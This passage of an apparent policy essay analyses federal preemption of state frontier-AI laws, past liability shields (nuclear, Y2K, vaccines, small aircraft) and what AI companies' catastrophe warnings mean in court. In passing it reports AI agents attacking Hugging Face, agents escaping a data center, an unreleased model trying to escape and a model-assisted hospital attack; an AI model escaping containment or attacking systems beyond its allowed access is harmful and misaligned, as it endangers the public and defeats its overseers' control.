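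Anthropic had reason to distrust federal officials, who had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. That concern explains why federal orders should require strong evidence, but not why state courts, which no president controls, should lose the power to issue similar orders.

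After several days of criticism, Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. He wanted to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down its models. His remarks on preemption did not promise that states could order a lab to use that capacity.

Amodei went further in his November essay. In passages quoted by thezvi, he wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, that states should be free to exceed it "in most areas", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. This position is better than the draft's, though he doesn't specify the exceptions for states. A bill that followed his advice on liability would need careful drafting, because the car safety statute in *Geier* had a clause to the same effect and the injured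 driver still lost.

### The argument for one national standard

A model trained in California can reach every other state on the day of its release, and AI agents that escaped from a data center in Texas wouldn't stay in Texas. States have no intelligence services or diplomats, so they can't easily judge what foreign developers are doing or bargain with those developers' governments. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

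Compliance is also a burden. If five states demanded five different audits of the same model, the developer's safety staff would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on the model. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the same panel that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His association has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what safety reports would cost a handful of very large developers.

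These points are good reasons for a federal duty, but they don't show that state duties should disappear. A state that hosts AI companies may require too little caution, because it collects taxes from them while most victims of an accident would live elsewhere. A federal minimum would correct this. A state with no AI companies might demand too much caution, causing delays that cost people elsewhere money, and only a federal limit on state requirements would correct that. The state frontier laws passed so far show little sign of such excess. OpenAI and Anthropic even supported the Illinois law, although it requires audits.

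Congress also doesn't need a ceiling to deal with rules that contradict each other. Schruers's example of such a contradiction was a set of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption.

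The strongest argument for exclusive federal power concerns orders to halt a model. A judge in one state who suspended a model might cut off hospitals and power companies in the other 49, and two courts might issue incompatible orders. But a catastrophe would also cross state lines. Congress could let federal courts review such orders quickly, or let a federal order override them, and still allow state courts to act when the Commerce Department does nothing.

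The main objection to a ceiling is that it can leave people with less protection than they have now. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) raised this objection to the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, calling the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but net-negative as written because of its sweeping preemption. The draft would have reduced the states' power to regulate how companies develop AI, but McGuireWoods found that it would leave in place state consumer-protection and common-law claims, which rest on general law.

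Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said Anthropic's draft was weaker in places than existing state law, including on internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He also quoted Anthropic's condition from June that Congress should not preempt state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the company's framework. However, the draft would let a judge halt a model that a company was using only internally, which thezvi, a harsh critic, called a big improvement. That power would have no effect if the Commerce Department never asked a judge to act, and the states would already have given up their own powers.

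A ceiling also makes mistakes harder to fix. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not tighten the standards for evaluators and states could not add their own, so stricter standards would require another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, said a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Fiefia made a similar complaint about a three-year ban on state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June House draft contained such a ban, but the official summary of the July bill does not list one.

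The other reply is that three states have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has passed none. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, OpenAI would have had few state laws to recommend as a federal model a year later. States are not always dependable, since Colorado weakened its law and Fiefia had to withdraw his safety bill this year. But unlike a weak federal ceiling, a failure in one state doesn't prevent the others from passing stronger laws.

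### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate and take control in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changes the bill from a ceiling on state law to a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. She has not released the full text. One hard question is who would decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state required reports sooner than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident.

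The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will still need four Republicans to overcome a Senate filibuster. They are also far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and the president has asked for a national standard that limits the states. In September, sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

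Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

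## What earlier liability limits did

Since the 1950s Congress has limited lawsuits over nuclear power, vaccines, small aircraft and the year 2000 computer problem, each time because companies or their insurers feared claims they might not survive. Victims fare very differently under the four laws, and there is good evidence about the effect on safety only for the aircraft law.

### Nuclear power

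In the mid-1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would cover each plant for only about $60 million. A government study of March 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. It offered no reliable estimate of its probability, since the industry had almost no operating record. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, required operators to buy the insurance available, added up to $500 million of government money and barred any claim beyond the combined $560 million. After the worst accident, that sum would have paid for 8 percent of the property damage, with nothing left to compensate for the deaths.

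Since then, the industry's own money has replaced the government's. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a 2025 fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, describes the current system. Operators buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays part of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. With 95 reactors in the pool, these payments could reach about $15 billion, and a 5 percent surcharge could add $750 million. Including the site's own insurance, the total is a little over $16 billion. An accident that caused $40 billion in damage would leave victims about $24 billion short, and Congress has promised only to consider whether to provide more.

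In return for the cap, victims can collect compensation more easily. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the system no-fault insurance, although operators give up the right to contest fault only if the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". It made no such declaration after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, yet insurers began advancing living expenses to families almost as soon as Pennsylvania's governor advised them to evacuate. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. That was well within the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the accident did not test the cap.

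The cap also operates alongside strict regulation. Every power reactor operator must have a federal license, which requires liability insurance. The commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. A cap weakens an operator's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, but the inspectors can still compel it to take precautions. The pool also gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, since a company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

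In principle, the cap's yearly value to a reactor's operator is the average damage above the limit, or E[max(D − L, 0)], where D is the damage the reactor causes in a year and L is the limit. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated this value by fitting a curve, the log-logistic distribution, to insurance premiums and the commission's estimate of the probability of the worst case. The premiums, which were for the first $160 million of coverage, reflected what insurers expected smaller accidents to cost. Dubin and Rothwell valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) before 1982, when the limit was $560 million. Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988, and a post on Daily Kos gives their estimate for the later period as $22 million.

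Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the first estimate from $60 million to $6–15 million, and the second from $22 million to $2.2–5.5 million. Congress's audit office made a lower estimate in 1975, of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor in 2001 prices, according to a fact sheet from the anti-nuclear group NIRS.

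The estimates differ so much because premiums mostly reflect small accidents, while the subsidy depends entirely on enormous ones. A modest error about small accidents can change the shape of the whole curve relating an accident's size to its probability. Suppose an accident above the cap leaves $50 billion uncovered on average. If one happens every 10,000 reactor-years, the cap is worth $5 million per reactor-year, but if one happens every 100,000, it is worth $500,000. Ninety-five reactors running for fifty years would probably have no such accident at either rate, so we could not determine which rate is right even from a long safety record.

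Critics think the present pool is far too small. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, says even the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster is more than 15 times the American pool. If half of that cost fell outside what Price-Anderson covers, the rest would still be several times the pool. Without a cap, however, victims still might not be paid in full, because the operator could go bankrupt first.

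Congress also wrote the law to last only ten years, to help a new industry get started. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) notes that Congress never repealed it. In 2024, Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. Everyone knew the date of this problem, known as Y2K, but not how much damage it would do. *Distributing Liability* (Mulvin, 2020), a history of the legal battle, reports that the research firm Gartner predicted up to $1 trillion in damages claims, more than its estimate for repairs. A Gartner director had seen estimates as high as $3 trillion but admitted that "Nobody really knows". The first lawsuit settled for just $250,000. A Michigan supermarket had sued because its new cash registers crashed when customers used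 credit cards expiring after 1999.

Companies told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they were reluctant to share how their repairs were going, even though the information would help others, because they might be sued if it proved wrong. Congress responded with the first of two laws, the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). Under the Act, private plaintiffs generally could not use a company's labeled disclosure to prove that its contents were true. To win a suit over a false disclosure, they had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless.

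The same law created an antitrust exemption. Until July 14, 2001, competitors could work together if their only purpose was to prevent or correct Y2K failures, or to share information that would help. The exemption did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market or fix prices or output, and Congress instructed courts to interpret it narrowly. The same exemption for AI would let labs test models together and warn each other about flaws. It probably would not protect the slowdown that Amodei wants a waiver for, because a court could treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to fix output.

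The second law, the *Y2K Act* (1999), limited lawsuits over the failures themselves. The US Chamber of Commerce and about ninety industry representatives had lobbied for it, and President Clinton signed it after threatening a veto. Before suing, a plaintiff had to give written notice and wait 30 days, then another 60 if the defendant proposed a repair. In most cases outside contract law, a defendant owed only its own share of the loss, even if the other defendants could not pay theirs. There were exceptions for fraud and for some consumers and people of modest means. The act capped punitive damages only for small businesses and individuals without much money.

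The act covered failures before 2003 and did not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Mulvin describes a date error at a hospital in Sheffield, England, that gave 154 pregnant women incorrect results from prenatal tests. An American patient physically injured by such an error would have kept her ordinary right to sue. By contrast, SB 3444, the Illinois bill to limit liability for AI catastrophes, would have taken away claims once enough people had died or suffered serious injury.

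The president of the trial lawyers' association warned that limits on lawsuits would discourage repairs. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee reported that the United States had spent about $100 billion and suffered only minor computer failures. It partly credited information sharing, along with the amount of work done and careful contingency planning. Experts had also overestimated the danger from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips to fail, but later tests suggested 0.001 percent.

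The expected boom in Y2K lawsuits did not come either. Ten days into the new year, the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers May Become Target as Y2K Lawsuit Bonanza Fades* (2000) was already calling it a bust. Congress's audit office searched for cases and reported in *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) that it had found 95 that raised Y2K issues, 42 of them filed late enough to use the act. Parties invoked the act in only 18 of those 42 cases, and in 15 of the 18 the defendant invoked it first.

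These numbers are weak evidence of whether the 1999 act worked. Few systems failed, so few people had reason to sue, and the audit office could not count disputes that were settled privately after the required notices. Clinton signed the act less than six months before the deadline, when much of the repair work was already under way. The case that the 1998 act helped is stronger, because it came earlier and removed an obstacle that companies had complained about, but nobody has measured how much more they disclosed because of it.

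### Vaccines

Fear of lawsuits drove companies out of the vaccine business before Congress acted. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine suits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

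The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund to pay people injured by vaccines. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. An injured person must first bring a claim against the government in a special court, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The government keeps a table of known injuries and the periods after vaccination in which they appear. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid out more than $5 billion.

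A claimant who is dissatisfied with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. In *Bruesewitz* the Court read this as barring every claim that a safer design was possible. Justice Sotomayor objected that nobody would then make manufacturers keep their designs up to date. The majority answered that federal regulators oversee vaccines and that the act requires doctors to report bad reactions. A whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s, but government-funded trials helped bring that about. The change therefore does not show that manufacturers remain as careful when people can't sue them over a design.

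The vaccine injury table works because doctors have given the same vaccines to millions of children and know roughly which reactions to expect, and how soon. No one could write such a table for AI catastrophes. A fund could still pay claimants regardless of fault, but they would have to prove causation case by case.

### Small aircraft

The best evidence on safety comes from small private planes. Manufacturers could once be sued over any plane they had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. By the early 1990s Cessna had stopped making small piston-engine planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred most claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Pilots' associations wanted manufacturers to stay in business, so they lobbied for the law even though their members would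 lose the right to bring such claims.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to study whether pilots take less care when they can sue someone else for an accident. This is usually hard to tell because a change in liability affects manufacturers too. If manufacturers pay a smaller share of an accident's cost, pilots have more reason to be careful and manufacturers have less, so accidents could become either more or less common. But the manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. Any sudden change in accidents after 1994 would therefore come mostly from changes in how pilots and owners behaved.

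The researchers analyzed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records of more than 210,000 covering 1982 to 2003. They compared planes above and below the age limit, before and after the law, while allowing for a plane's model, year of manufacture and the general effect of age. In their preferred estimate, the law reduced the probability that an old plane would have an accident in a given year by 11.2 percent, from a base of 0.74 percent. Other ways of accounting for age gave reductions of 10 to 19 percent.

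They also tested the result in several ways. The risk fell by 11.6 percent when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The effect disappeared when they pretended Congress had passed the law in 1987. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The journal version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), reached the same conclusion, and Tabarrok gives its estimate as 13.6 percent in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

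Pilots and owners seem to have become more cautious. They retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night. They also wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. The evidence on serious accidents is weaker. The 2008 paper estimates that the law would prevent 58 deaths a year, assuming that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. But it finds a decline only in minor accidents. Tabarrok reports that in the published version, both minor and major accidents without mechanical failure declined.

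Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They blame this for a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes, which kept older, more dangerous ones in use and raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent. The recession of the early 1980s must have depressed sales too, so liability may not explain the whole fall. AI companies could make a similar argument if lawsuits stopped them from replacing a flawed model with a safer one, but they would have to show that this was happening, and they currently replace their models every few months.

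The study of pilots is poor support for an AI liability shield. Pilots can prevent many accidents by not flying at night, but the patients in the hospital attack described earlier could not have made the model safer, whoever was liable. The aircraft law reflects this difference, because it lets people who were not aboard sue the manufacturer however old the plane is. An AI developer, unlike the manufacturer of a 30-year-old Cessna, can also usually monitor its model, correct it or withdraw it. A developer that bore none of the loss would have less reason to do any of these things.

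Helland and Tabarrok are cautious about applying their result elsewhere, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of information about safety. The closest comparison in AI is with professional users. A hospital that couldn't sue over a diagnostic tool might check the tool's results more carefully, which gives some support to the RISE Act's approach to doctors and lawyers. But the developer could respond by testing the tool less, an effect the aircraft study was designed to exclude.

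### Which of these features the AI proposals have

| Law | Who pays when victims can't sue the company | Who checks safety | End date | Could anyone measure the risk at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Insurers and the industry pool up to the cap, then nobody | Federal licensing agency | Ten years at first, now 2065 | No |
| Vaccine act, 1986 | A fund financed by a tax on doses | Food and Drug Administration | None | Largely |
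| Aircraft law, 1994 | Nobody, but people not aboard can still sue | Federal Aviation Administration | None | Yes |
| Y2K Act, 1999 | Nobody, but claims for physical injury survive | No special agency | Failures before 2003 | No |

Under all of these laws, physically injured bystanders can sue or claim from a fund, except for losses above the nuclear cap. SB 3444 would have left them with neither option whenever a developer met the bill's conditions. The RISE Act and SB 813 also have no compensation fund, though under the RISE Act the victim can at least sue a professional.

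Some AI proposals provide for outside checks on safety. SB 813 would have protected only developers certified by a private panel, a much weaker check than a federal agency with on-site inspectors. The FRONTIER Act provides for a stronger regulator, since it would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model, but it would not shield developers from damages claims. Its relief consists mainly of displacing state AI laws.

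The SANDBOX Act sets an end date for each waiver. End dates work best when the problem is temporary. Y2K relief could expire because the year 2000 passed. Price-Anderson also had an expiry date, but operators still wanted the liability cap when that date arrived, and Congress kept extending it. Amodei describes coordination among companies as a stopgap until Congress regulates the pace of AI, so an antitrust waiver could expire when that law took effect. Without a fixed end date as well, the waiver might last indefinitely if Congress never passed the law.

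No AI proposal can rely on a measured risk of catastrophe, because there is no record of such accidents. The closest precedent is therefore nuclear power in 1957, and following it would mean a licensing agency and guaranteed money for victims as well as a cap on liability. Because there are so few frontier developers, the amount each contributes would need a different formula. If the five companies that SB 3444 was expected to protect joined a pool on today's nuclear terms, with $500 million of insurance and $158 million from each company, it would hold about $1.3 billion. The hospital attack did $1.2 billion in property damage alone, which would leave about $100 million for 120 seriously injured patients. But these companies could afford far more. If each promised $10 billion, the pool would hold $50 billion, and each company would have a strong financial reason to make sure the other four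 were careful.

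## Whether the warnings are a tactic, and what they do in court

Legislators depend partly on what AI companies tell them because there is no record of AI catastrophes. The companies' critics often conflate three accusations: that executives don't believe their own warnings, that they believe the warnings but exploit them, and that the warnings help the companies whatever anyone intends.

Each accusation needs its own evidence. To show that executives are lying, a critic would need signs of what they think in private, such as emails that dismiss the danger. Evidence of exploitation would be a pattern of a company promoting safety measures that suit its business and resisting those that don't. To show that warnings help companies regardless of intent, a critic would need to demonstrate an effect, such as more investment or less attention to the harm AI already does, and rule out other causes.

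### Reasons for suspicion

Claiming that a product may be too powerful to control also advertises its power, and the timing of the warnings makes them look like a sales tactic. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. Amodei published his call for a slowdown a little over three months later, and the company made its prospectus public on October 26. OpenAI was also preparing a listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

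Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presented its share offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. An investor who took the warnings seriously therefore had an extra reason to buy.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes but thinks his commercial ambition outweighs his concern, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring every lab to adopt Anthropic's testing practices would cost Anthropic little. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

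Asking for costly rules and relief at the same time adds to the suspicion, and Ferguson was referring to this when he spoke of "moat-digging". On the right, Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further. He suggests on RedState that AI companies are preparing the public for a bargain in which they accept federal supervision and get government-backed protection from lawsuits, much as vaccine makers did. Kendal admits there is "scant evidence" of this. The best support for his theory is OpenAI's testimony for SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, but the reported testimony didn't use the risk of catastrophe to argue for the shield, and OpenAI later disowned the shield. Amodei's opposition to weakening tort liability counts against the theory in Anthropic's case.

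Most of this evidence suggests exploitation rather than lying. The closest thing to evidence of lying is a difference in tone between Anthropic's public warnings and its prospectus. The prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it does so only briefly, treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The prospectus gives little sign that he considers the risk so high.

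Either Anthropic exaggerates the danger to the public or it understates it to investors. The second seems more likely, because the lawyers who draft a prospectus try to make a company look normal. The difference between the public warnings and the prospectus also weakens the theory that the warnings are marketing for the share sale, since the prospectus would be the obvious place for more talk of extinction if such talk sold shares.

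### Reasons to think the companies mean it

Some of the warnings came before the companies were powerful. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). He had no chatbot to sell then and no rivals to shut out. The newsletter writer Alberto similarly says that Amodei wanted safety regulation long before he could influence it. This history rules out the idea that the companies invented the danger for the 2026 share offerings, though early sincerity doesn't prove that a person is still sincere.

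People without shares in AI companies also believe in the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google that year mainly so he could criticize the company freely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is well below Amodei's range, but these researchers evidently thought the risk was real.

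Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in dangerous industries usually downplay the risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to control talk of danger, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from such talk.

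Some companies have asked for binding tests. Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier lab, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law that requires annual audits. Karpf's objection applies here, because a company gives up little by making such requests, so they are weak evidence of what it believes. Sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks just after listing its shares. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. That dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle, although the principle at stake wasn't preventing extinction.

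The accusation of lying therefore has little support, at least for Anthropic. The accusation of exploitation is much more plausible, and it can be true even if the warnings are sincere. An executive can honestly fear a technology and also notice that the remedies he favors would hurt his competitors more than his own company.

### Motive, truth and relief

A bad motive doesn't make a warning false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way, and we should rely on other evidence rather than conclude that the models are safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, regardless of what Amodei hoped to gain by writing about it.

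Motive matters more when only the company can check the facts. If Anthropic reports that an unreleased model tried to escape and lets nobody outside the company examine the records, its word is the only evidence, and its financial interest is a good reason to trust it less. Outside evaluators would reduce the need to guess at motives if they were independent, but Karpf doubts they would be.

A true warning does not justify relief either. The owner of a fireworks factory may be right that it could blow up the neighborhood, but that is no reason to exempt him from the fire code. He would have to show that some part of the code stopped him from making the factory safer. Likewise, a proven risk of catastrophe would meet only the first of the four conditions for relief described earlier.

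### Whether the warnings draw attention from present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies by distracting people from harms that are already happening, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this distraction in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the first half of 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style was consistent.

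Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter if they occurred. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | February, 3,000 Americans | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June, 4,800 Americans |
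| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in February, more capable of causing immediate harm too. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result barely missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The effect disappeared in June's larger sample, where every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

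These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry, but they don't settle whether companies benefit from the warnings. Participants read news headlines, not warnings from a company that wanted something from Congress. They also answered in the same survey, so the experiments don't show how months of such news would affect them. Unlike a survey participant, a legislature has limited time and may have to choose between two bills. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

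Swoboda and colleagues doubt that politicians have been distracted either. They point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also reject the claim that talk of extinction caused the AI investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though the examples are easy to check.

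The warnings could also suit companies that would rather debate extinction than layoffs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This explains why the warnings may do companies little political harm, but it isn't evidence that companies benefit from them.

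### What a warning proves in court

Warnings can hurt the companies in court. The hearsay rule keeps many out-of-court statements from a jury, but plaintiffs can use a company's own statements against it. The California suit by advocacy groups already relies on executives' warnings to show what the companies knew, and the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on Amodei's essay. A judge can still exclude a statement that would prejudice jurors more than inform them. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a judge might well exclude Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction, because it has little to do with how a chatbot talks to an unhappy teenager.

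VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew". This is a fair guide to negligence but too simple for strict liability, where a plaintiff doesn't always have to prove foreseeability or knowledge. How much a warning helps therefore depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove.

In the hospital attack, the developer would probably argue that it isn't liable because the intruder's crime was unforeseeable. That argument would be very hard to make if the developer had published the same warning that appears in Anthropic's prospectus, that people could misuse its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks".

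The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the exact steps that led from its model to the hospitals. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, predicts this defense from developers of autonomous agents and argues that accepting it would misplace responsibility. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not every step toward it. A warning about attacks on infrastructure is therefore far more useful to the hospitals than one about human extinction.

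**Breach.** A warning helps show how much danger the company saw, and so how much care it had to take. The patients still have to identify something the company should have done differently, such as testing the safeguard for longer. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing the model can itself be careless if too much risk remains after every available precaution. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended against a lawsuit over a model's dangerous misbehavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it told a court that it had tested a chatbot thoroughly before release.

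**Causation.** A warning can't show that a particular model contributed to the attack or that better testing would have stopped it. But it may help the plaintiff indirectly. Ramakrishnan explains that judges often let a case with weak evidence of causation go to a jury when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

A public warning can prove that a company knew about a risk, at least for the kind of harm the warning describes. To show recklessness, plaintiffs also have to prove from the company's conduct that it disregarded the risk. A jury would have trouble calling a developer reckless if it warned about hacking and then spent heavily on containing its agents, but the same warning would be damning if the developer skipped the tests to meet a launch date.

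Recklessness also matters because it can lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk them by arguing that it released a dangerous model because it couldn't make the model any safer. But *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* counts the limited availability of punitive damages among the main weaknesses of current law.

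Evidence about one user or one model is usually stronger than a general warning. In February 2026 an 18-year-old opened fire at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over discussions of gun violence but had not told the authorities, although some members of its safety team urged it to. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence, among other claims. If they can prove that staff saw this particular danger and managers overruled them, they will have little need to cite Altman's remark about the end of the world.

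**Strict liability.** A warning could also support a strict liability claim. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping tigers, and a company that admits it can't reliably control its models supplies some of the evidence for this comparison. The company might defend itself against a negligence claim by arguing that nobody knows how to make its models safer, but that argument comes close to the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. Its main protection is that judges rarely add to the list of such activities.

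### Why a warning rarely excuses the company

Warnings can protect a seller when they reach someone who can act on them, such as a radiologist who reads about a diagnostic tool's limits. But a patient in one of the hospitals learns nothing useful from an essay about AI agents taking over the internet, and she never agreed to bear the risk. VandeHei and Allen expect defense lawyers to argue that the labs spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. Only the work offers much of a defense, because warnings without it show that the company understood the danger and did nothing.

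A prospectus is a partial exception. If Anthropic's shares collapsed after an accident, shareholders would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden a risk disclosed there. The same disclosure could also help the hospitals sue Anthropic. Because disclosure offers protection against investors, companies routinely list every danger their lawyers can think of, which is one reason not to treat the prospectus as a confession.

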